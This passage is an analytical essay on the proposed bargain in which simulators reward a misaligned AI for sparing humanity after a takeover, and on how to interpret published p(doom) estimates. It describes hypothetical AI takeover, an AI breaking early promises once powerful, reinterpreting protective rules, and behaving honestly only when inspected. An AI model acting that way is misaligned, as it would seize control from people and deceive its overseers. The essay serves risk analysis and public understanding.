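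Another commenter thought survivors could fairly easily secure human control of the whole solar system in the long run. They would mostly have to compensate the AI for its restraint during and just after the takeover, and giving people one planetary system later would add very little to that. The commenter doubted that most people would consider this outcome extremely bad.

Others do consider it extremely bad. In the same exchange, another commenter said killing billions would be vastly less bad than ending humanity's future, because a few billion people is only a few decades of population growth. This commenter thought most ordinary moral views agree, since people generally believe they should be good stewards of the future. Someone who judges outcomes this way will see Earth's survival as a minor consolation, because the survivors would keep one planet while the AI could use billions of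 galaxies for something nobody values.

The commenter who expected people to accept life in the solar system also cared mainly about the long-term future, and thought an AI takeover would be worse than human extinction from something like a pandemic. After a pandemic, primates or other related animals might evolve into another intelligent species, and the commenter had more hope for that civilization than for misaligned AIs. If that is right, the survivors' good lives do little to make up for what the AI does everywhere else.

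Matolcsi wants the bargain for the sake of his friends and their children, but he says that keeping Earth and losing the rest of the universe would still be a huge tragedy on the view that more resources allow more good. He also quotes Paul Christiano's warning that letting AI take over would be a serious and irreversible decision, and probably a mistake even if billions of people didn't die. A society that has lost control cannot correct such a mistake, even if its people are content at first and regret it later.

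One of his critics expected an AI to take the world apart rather than leave people alone, and to remake everything in whatever form best suited its goals, perhaps including some trade with humans elsewhere. If an AI could rebuild brains from scratch, the critic thought, even "dying" would no longer have a clear meaning. The critic is predicting that the AI will choose a form of survival that takes fewer resources than a living Earth. Whether it does depends on what the buyers offer and on how well the AI understands what they want.

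### Asking for the right thing

Soares argued in 2022 that people could not describe what they wanted precisely enough to trade with an AI for it. He gave the example of someone asking an AI to fill half the universe with diamonds, which are far easier to describe than a good future for humanity. Even with a chemist's description of how the carbon atoms bond, the AI would have to guess about much else and might make something worthless to the person who had asked.

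Training the AI on examples of good and bad outcomes might not help. People sometimes label things as good that only look good, and a clever AI could notice this and conclude that its task was to produce whatever people would label as good. Soares also thought that most people would quickly go mad if an AI immediately gave everyone exactly what they wished for. He suspected that anyone who could specify what they wanted precisely enough to avoid such failures could build an aligned AI and would not need to bargain.

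Matolcsi replies that he mainly wants the AI to leave people alive on Earth and keep them from destroying themselves, and that he isn't asking for the best possible future. To earn its reward, the AI only has to predict what the simulators will approve of, much as it learned during training to predict which actions people would reward. He admits that this prediction is harder because the AI has never dealt with the simulators, and that the AI won't get everything right. But he considers it an ordinary prediction problem, and not an especially hard one.

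His answer works best for the simplest request, which is to leave people alone. The AI can start from the way they already live, so it needs no theory of what makes life good. The simulators, rather than people on Earth, check whether the AI has understood the request, and they can refuse to reward an AI that keeps people in a zoo and claims they are free. In Soares's example, the person making the deal had to inspect the AI's mind without help.

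The reply is weaker where the AI has to interpret its instructions in new situations. Suppose a government enslaves its people, or parents redesign their children until the children hardly resemble present-day humans. An AI told to leave people alone might not intervene in the first case, and in the second it might decide that the children were no longer the humans it had promised to protect. People can correct a system's mistakes repeatedly during training, but this AI has to settle on a rule early on and keep it for a billion years, and if its world is real, no simulator will correct it.

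Soares's objection is also stronger against the improvements, since the AI must decide which changes would make life better. Correctly predicting what the buyer wants helps people only if the buyer wants what is good for them. If the most likely buyer is an alien who wants human brains for a ritual, an AI that predicts this correctly will prepare the brains for it.

### Whether the protection would last

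Matolcsi wants the protection to last at least a billion years, but a bargain could secure much less time. One commenter on his post treated the deal as a negotiation in which humanity's share, and therefore how long people would be preserved, depends on its chance of winning. The commenter had no idea whether that would be an hour, a year or a billion years.

Another commenter pointed out that an AI could spare people at first, then decide their fate once it could run powerful simulations and work out whether anyone would really reward it for sparing them. If not, it could kill everyone then, and it would never have to give up Earth's share of the sunlight. The reply was that most of the AI's loss comes early, before it is very intelligent, so it would gain little by killing people later. But even a small gain would be reason enough for an AI with no concern for people to kill them. Matolcsi's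 terms are meant to rule this out by requiring the AI to bind itself before it is intelligent enough to discover where it is.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, the companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives two reasons to expect that a young AI's promise would not bind the superintelligence it grew into. One is that the AI would have no sense of honour. People usually keep promises because a good reputation helps them make further deals. Natural selection could not easily produce people who kept their word only when their reputation was at stake, so people evolved a general distaste for cheating. AI training is unlikely to produce the same instinct. Even if developers trained an AI to keep deals, it might end up wanting something only loosely connected to keeping them, much as humans evolved tastes that helped their ancestors reproduce and now satisfy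 them with ice cream.

People often break their promises when they are much stronger than the other side. European settlers broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. A superintelligence would likewise not have to fear punishment from humans, so it would gain nothing by giving up resources to keep an old promise. It might not even regard the promise as its own, just as most adults don't feel bound by what they promised at the age of four.

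The argument is about deals with living humans, such as letting an AI grow into a superintelligence in return for a share of the universe. People cannot tell which AIs would keep such a deal, so they might release a treacherous AI as readily as an honest one. The AI therefore gains nothing by being honest. If Anyone Builds It compares the AI to a used-car dealer who is honest with mechanics because they can spot a broken car, but cheats everyone else.

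Partners who can examine each other's reasoning could make a deal that both would keep. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a program called FairBot, which plays a one-off prisoner's dilemma after examining the other player's code. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other player will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that any two FairBots will cooperate, even if their code is written in different programming languages. Another program can therefore get FairBot's cooperation only by cooperating in return.

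Like the mechanics in the comparison, Matolcsi's simulators examine the AI's new code, with superintelligent help, before they reward it. A false promise would therefore gain the AI nothing, and an AI in the real world can't be sure that nobody is examining it. This gives it a reason to make protecting humans one of its real goals while it is young. After that, it doesn't need honour or fear of punishment to keep its promise, because it has the goal of protecting humans. An agent normally has a reason to keep its goals, since changing them would make it less likely to achieve them.

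Some AIs might keep sparing people without changing their goals. Soares discussed a similar case in the comments, a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her once he is safe. On arrival he no longer needs her, but Soares would pay anyway. When he imagines not paying, he imagines a world in which the driver predicted this and left him to die, so his reason for paying does not depend on a promise. An AI that reasoned this way could go on sparing people after learning that its world was real, because the simulators reward only the kind of AI that would. This works only if the simulators can predict what the AI will do much later and the AI cares about what it gains in other worlds.

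An AI that relies on changing its goals may do it badly. If Anyone Builds It warns that a young AI could be wrong about how it will think once it matures. It might sincerely write a rule against harming humans, only for a far more intelligent successor to find a reading of "harm" that permits almost anything. Inspectors would notice the flaw in a simulation and withhold the planets, but nobody would do so in the real world. The prospect of inspection gives the AI a reason to get the rule right, but not the ability. Matolcsi lets it take as long as it needs but forbids it to become much more intelligent before it has finished, and it may need that intelligence to write a rule that lasts.

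A small chance of failure also adds up over a billion years. A constant annual chance of failure would have to be about one in 10 billion or lower for the protection to have a 90% chance of lasting that long. At one in a million a year, the protection would have a 99.99% chance of lasting for the next century, so Matolcsi's main wish, that his friends and their children should not be killed, would very probably come true. But it would almost certainly fail within the billion years, leaving their distant descendants unprotected.

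## How to read a published probability of doom

A future in which an AI owns the galaxies while people live peacefully on Earth for a billion years counts as doom in some forecasts and as survival in others. Two people who both expected that future could give very different values for p(doom), one nearly 100% and the other nearly zero. To compare the figures, a reader has to know which event each person means, by when, from what cause and under what conditions.

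### Four numbers from one forecaster

In April 2023, Paul Christiano gave separate probabilities for several bad outcomes because some people had misinterpreted a few numbers he had quoted on a podcast. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Event | Christiano's probability, April 2023 |
|---|---|
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for any reason within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
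| AI takeover | 22% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano's 22% for takeover combines 15% for humans building AI systems that take over and 7% for humans building AI that doesn't take over but builds smarter AI that does. He thought most people would die in about half of these takeovers, which gives 11%. He gave another 9% to most people dying for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism, either as a direct result of powerful AI or in the rapid change that followed. The 11% and 9% add up to the 20% in the table.

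The 46% is the sum of 22% for AI takeover, 9% for other mass deaths and 15% for everything else that could ruin the future. The last group covers outcomes that need not involve any deaths or an AI takeover, such as people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments that they could never undo.

Christiano used "most" to mean more than half. He said the probability that more than half of humanity would die was fairly close to the share of people he expected to die on average. None of the four figures is a probability of extinction, since the survivors of a war that killed 60% of people might still recover. He admitted to blurring the difference between most people dying and everyone dying in the 46%, where he had treated the 9% as if those disasters would kill everyone.

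Anyone quoting Christiano's p(doom) could therefore give 11% or 46% without misquoting him. One commenter, who put the broadest outcome at 80–90%, had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%, so they disagreed less than the commenter had supposed.

Christiano also warned readers not to take the numbers too precisely. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, and he suggested treating his figures as having "0.5 significant figures". Only the 15% had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. The gap between 20% and 22% is therefore too small to be meaningful. But the 46% is more than four times the 11%, mostly because the two figures count different outcomes.

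These figures are now three and a half years old. Christiano sounds more alarmed in the warning that Semafor reported in September 2026 than in the 2023 list, but his quoted words don't include a percentage, so it's unclear which of the four figures he would now raise, or by how much.

Christiano's 2023 figures already allow for some chance of a bargain. When a commenter noticed that his numbers implied many people would survive a takeover, he answered that this was mainly because AIs might care about humans a small amount, and he named acausal trade among the plausible reasons. Lowering his 11% because of a possible bargain would therefore count part of its effect twice. Even if no takeover killed anyone, the 20% would fall only to 9%, and the 22% and 46% would not change.

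### Which event the figure covers

The most widely quoted survey figures combine extinction with loss of control. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It collected answers for the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In the main question on risk, researchers estimate how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

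According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Although the median doubled from 5% in 2023, the mean rose by only about two points, from 16.2%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached 10%. About one in ten invitees responded, and AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies.

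A researcher who gives 1% to extinction and 9% to disempowerment will answer 10%, and so will one who gives 9% to extinction and 1% to disempowerment. The first researcher may think extinction is unlikely because an AI would accept a bargain and spare people, but a reader can't tell that from the answer. The word "similarly" makes the question harder to interpret, because someone who thinks a billion years of freedom on Earth is far better than extinction might not count that outcome. Believing in the bargain would then lower their answer.

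*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The 10% covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. It only weakly supports the median answer from human researchers, since the models' training data probably included earlier surveys and much writing about them.

Leaders in AI safety gave higher figures in February 2026, before a meeting on existential risk. The organisers asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the range was 5% to 95%. One critic pointed out that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared certain views.

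Some of these respondents explained what they had counted. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought wouldn't necessarily make the future bad. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence. A third wondered how much control most people have over their lives even now. So two respondents could have imagined the same future, with humanity protected but powerless, and only one might have included it in their answer.

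Other surveys count much less severe outcomes as catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. Its examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a financial crash that killed no one could qualify.

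NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* mentions that study just after a 10% estimate from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton thought 10% was not an unreasonable estimate of the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade, and that he added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it". A million deaths would be enough to count in the study, but killing everyone would mean more than 8,000 times as many. NDTV also presents the experts' figure as a single 10% chance of catastrophe, but they gave more than 10% to each of 18 risks.

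Headlines often add the word "could". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports an estimate from a safety researcher at Anthropic for the next ten years. Read literally, the headline gives the chance that AI will become able to kill everyone, but the researcher may well have meant the chance that it will do so. The bargain would change only the second probability, because it gives an AI that could kill everyone a reason not to.

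### Deadlines and causes

The main AI Impacts question has no deadline. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says one of the question's four versions covers only the next 100 years, and in 2023 the median answer was 10% for one version and 5% for the other three. AI Impacts considers the finding robust, since a 5% chance within a century implies at least 5% over all time. But a deadline should lower the answer unless people expect nearly all the danger to come before it. The medians may be similar because respondents do expect this, or because many chose a small round number without thinking much about the date.

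*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that wording a question differently can substantially change the answers. For example, researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave even odds that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans. When AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts is unsure why the gap is so large.

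The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has asked about extinction separately. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says that an earlier tournament run by the institute produced an estimate near 3% for the chance of human extinction from AI this century. Leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of forecasts for the period up to 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. The 3% is lower than the AI Impacts median partly because it covers only extinction, but the two groups of forecasters were also different, so subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give the chance of disempowerment.

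Some percentages that look like the probability of an event are forecasts of what experts will say about it. *Introducing LEAP* presents a panel of AI experts whom the institute surveys repeatedly. The institute asked them what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the state of AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%. An expert could be certain that rapid progress won't happen and still expect 23% of colleagues to say it had. The report first presented the 23% as the probability of the scenario, and the institute corrected it after a critic objected.

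The cause matters as much as the date, because the bargain concerns only misaligned AI and wouldn't prevent other disasters. The question put to AI safety leaders doesn't mention AI. One respondent thought full extinction would be hard to bring about, and based most of their estimate on the wider effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war following the collapse of civilization. The AI Impacts question mentions AI, but it would also cover a pandemic that terrorists designed with an obedient AI.

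A blogger who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave a p(doom) of 2.6%, defined as the chance of misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone". The blogger gave a separate estimate of about 8% for people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Together these come to between 10% and 11%, close to the AI Impacts median, but someone who saw only the 2.6% might think the blogger far more optimistic than the average AI researcher.

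### What the forecaster takes for granted

The blogger's 2.6% comes from multiplying five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. The blogger gave a 90% chance that people would build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that present training methods would fail to align them, and a 30% chance that further research would fail too. There were then roughly even odds that a frightening but limited disaster would lead people to stop in time, and an 80% chance that the AI would be able to kill everyone. Exactly even odds at the fourth step would give

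0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.032,

so the published 2.6% implies about a 60% chance of stopping in time.

The blogger could therefore also say that there is an 80% chance of AI killing everyone if people build a misaligned superintelligence and don't stop it. Both numbers belong to the same forecast, even though they sound like opposite views. Readers often compare a pessimist's estimate of the risk once an AI is misaligned with an optimist's estimate of the overall risk.

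The last step also concerns whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would, so the blogger's estimate would not change even if every such AI accepted a bargain. The estimate is also a poor measure of disempowerment, because an AI that could take control might not be able to kill everyone. One commenter on the review thought present training methods might produce AIs that care about people slightly, enough to save them from extinction but not from permanent disempowerment. If so, the first 70% chance of success should lower the probability of extinction much more than the probability of losing control.

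The blogger had argued that even with a 90% chance of failure at each of five stages, the chance of failing at all of them is only 59%. Another commenter objected that this treats the steps as independent, and expected errors in the separate estimates to be correlated. Making each probability conditional on earlier failures is meant to address this, but is hard to do well. For example, if present methods had failed, people would have learned that alignment was harder than they thought, and would have to be less hopeful about further research.

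Christiano's figures depend on what people do to prevent a takeover. His 22% assumes realistic efforts. He gave about a 50% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over if people made no effort, compared with 15% with realistic efforts. If people never made any effort, and nothing else went wrong first, he thought the chance of an eventual takeover might be 80–90%. A commenter gave at least 95%, assuming that whatever people tried proved inadequate, which makes failure likely almost by definition. Christiano thought the meaning of "no effort" was seriously unclear.

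Similar conditions appear in surveys. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts 18 risks above 10% under business as usual, but only five when the experts assumed that people took pragmatic measures to reduce the risks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, in which the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses. Before the event, the average answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2% in 2023. The paper lists the added word as one likely reason, along with the self-selected audience, the use of ranges instead of exact answers, and more than two years of AI progress.

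A low estimate can also reflect any of several views. Greenblatt once understood Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, to put the chance that misaligned AI would kill all humans by 2032 at about one in a million, and asked which view explained it. Achiam might think that AI as capable as top human experts wouldn't exist by 2032, or that only much smarter AI could take over and it would arrive later. He might think misalignment would cause problems short of a takeover. Or he might think, as someone who trusted the bargain would, that a takeover was plausible but wouldn't kill everyone.

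Greenblatt then asked for a different number, the chance of a violent takeover by misaligned AI if AI at the level of top experts exists by 2032. He included takeovers by more powerful systems built later. Assuming the 2032 date removes disagreement about when such AI will arrive, and a takeover counts even if some people survive.

### In which world

Readers who take simulation seriously also need to know whether a forecast is about base reality or a simulation. Matolcsi thinks there is a good chance that we live in the kind of simulation he proposes. If we do, an AI that tried to kill everyone might fail because the simulators intervened.

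Suppose a person thinks there is a 5% chance of an AI killing everyone if our world is real. The same person gives even odds to our being in a simulation whose makers would always step in before anyone died. Their chance that everyone around them will die is then

0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025,

or 2.5%, although base reality is no safer than before. These numbers are only illustrative, and less kindly simulators might switch the whole world off.

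This source of hope is separate from the bargain, which could work even if the people in danger were certain that nobody was simulating them. A forecaster who believes in both could accidentally count the benefit twice. Matolcsi tentatively thinks that believing we are probably in a simulation shouldn't change what we do.

A forecaster who counts rescue in a simulation run by aliens or surviving humans as survival can also give a much lower probability of doom than one who counts the dead on this Earth, even if both expect the same events. Soares granted that a case for this kind of survival is easier to make, but telling people that they therefore won't really die didn't seem to him "a very honest presentation".

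### Turning one figure into three

With a few more assumptions, a probability of takeover can be turned into the other figures people quote. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance of AI takeover, and accepts Greenblatt's guesses that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing extinction and would kill half of humanity on average. The chance of extinction from takeover is

0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05,

and the expected share of people killed is

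0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10.

The same person could therefore report a 5% chance of extinction, expected deaths equal to 10% of humanity, or a 20% chance that humanity loses control. The 10% is an average across possible futures, equivalent to about 830 million deaths, rather than a prediction that about that many people will die. There is no takeover in four out of five of those futures, and in the remaining fifth the average toll is over four billion.

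The next table holds the chance of takeover at 20% and varies only how much motive AIs have to spare people. It uses the earlier variations on Greenblatt's estimate, each of which changes one of his guesses.

| Assumption about AIs that take over | Extinction | Expected deaths | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade of any kind | 13.6% | 16% | 20% |
| Greenblatt's estimate, which includes trade | 5% | 10% | 20% |
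| Every AI has a small motive to spare people | 1.8% | 8.6% | 20% |
| Industrial expansion kills nobody | 1.8% | 6% | 20% |

Greenblatt's estimate puts the risk of extinction almost two-thirds lower than it would be without trade, but expected deaths less than two-fifths lower. A perfect bargain would cut the risk of extinction to about an eighth of its level without trade. Expected deaths would still be more than a third of their level without trade, mainly because an AI might kill people while fighting for power.

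The last column stays the same because the bargain only covers whether an AI spares humans after a takeover. Only Matolcsi's separate offers to AIs with limited goals might change that column.

Two people could thus agree that takeover is 20% likely and still report chances of extinction of 14% and 2%. They might disagree only about whether distant civilizations would offer an AI something in return for sparing us, though a reader who saw just the extinction figures might think they disagreed about how hard it is to align AI or how soon it will become dangerous.

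Working backwards from a published figure is riskier. If the 10% median from AI Impacts referred entirely to AI takeovers, applying Greenblatt's guesses would give a 2.5% chance of extinction and an expected death toll of 5% of humanity. But the researchers surveyed may have included misuse, and AI Impacts did not ask them to divide their answers this way.

### What to tell the public

The dispute over the bargain is also about candour. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi concludes that he has a strong case against saying there is a more than 80% chance that AI will kill literally everyone. He wants people either to stop saying it or to explain where his argument fails. Someone could also reject that estimate without relying on any bargain, if they thought an AI takeover was less than 80% likely.

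Matolcsi was especially annoyed by the suggestion that future people might refuse to give up planets because they had better uses for them. He argued that if Soares and Yudkowsky believed this, they should add a caveat when they tell parents that AI will kill their children. The caveat would be that people could make those deaths much less likely by promising a billionth of their future resources, but that Soares and Yudkowsky would rather keep their options open. He respects utilitarians who care mainly about the long-term future, as long as they say so openly.

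He doesn't want anyone to call AI safe. He thinks it is still truthful to say there is a relatively big chance that AI will kill people's children, since the bargain might fail and a takeover could be very violent. But he would put more emphasis on the takeover itself, because a claim about takeover is easier to defend than the claim that everyone will die, and he thinks people dislike the idea of AIs ruling over them anyway.

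Soares thought Matolcsi's title was a misleading summary because he saw no trick that would fool an AI. He preferred his own summary, that AIs will kill us all, with a caveat about aliens buying brain records. His first suggestion for what to expect after AI rapidly surpasses humans was "oblivion".

If aliens revive a person from such a record, no forecast can settle whether that person has survived. The caveat is still useful, because without it listeners can't tell whether Soares thinks a continued existence of some kind is impossible or merely thinks it doesn't count as survival.

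Greenblatt prefers to talk about the chance of a "violent" takeover, meaning one that kills or harms many people. He thinks an AI that took over probably wouldn't kill literally everyone, but would be quite likely to kill billions. The term stays accurate even if a bargain saves a remnant of humanity. But it could cover both a takeover that killed a few thousand people and one that killed seven billion, so readers given a probability of violent takeover also need an estimate of the death toll.

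He also thinks that moderate differences in these estimates should rarely change what people do. Similarly, Christiano said in 2023 that it mattered whether the chance of everyone literally dying was 10%, 50% or 90%, but that the answer made little difference to his own priorities, because a world run by AIs that care little about humans looks bad for people either way. For someone whose aim is to prevent takeover, the relevant number is the same 20% in every row of the table above.

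The table matters more to someone who cares mainly about whether their family lives, because expected deaths fall from 16% in the first row to 6% in the last. But 6% would still be far above the risks people normally accept from a new technology. The blogger who estimated 2.6% compared that risk to riding in a car with a ten-year-old driving for the first time, and wanted the world to do much more to prevent an AI catastrophe.
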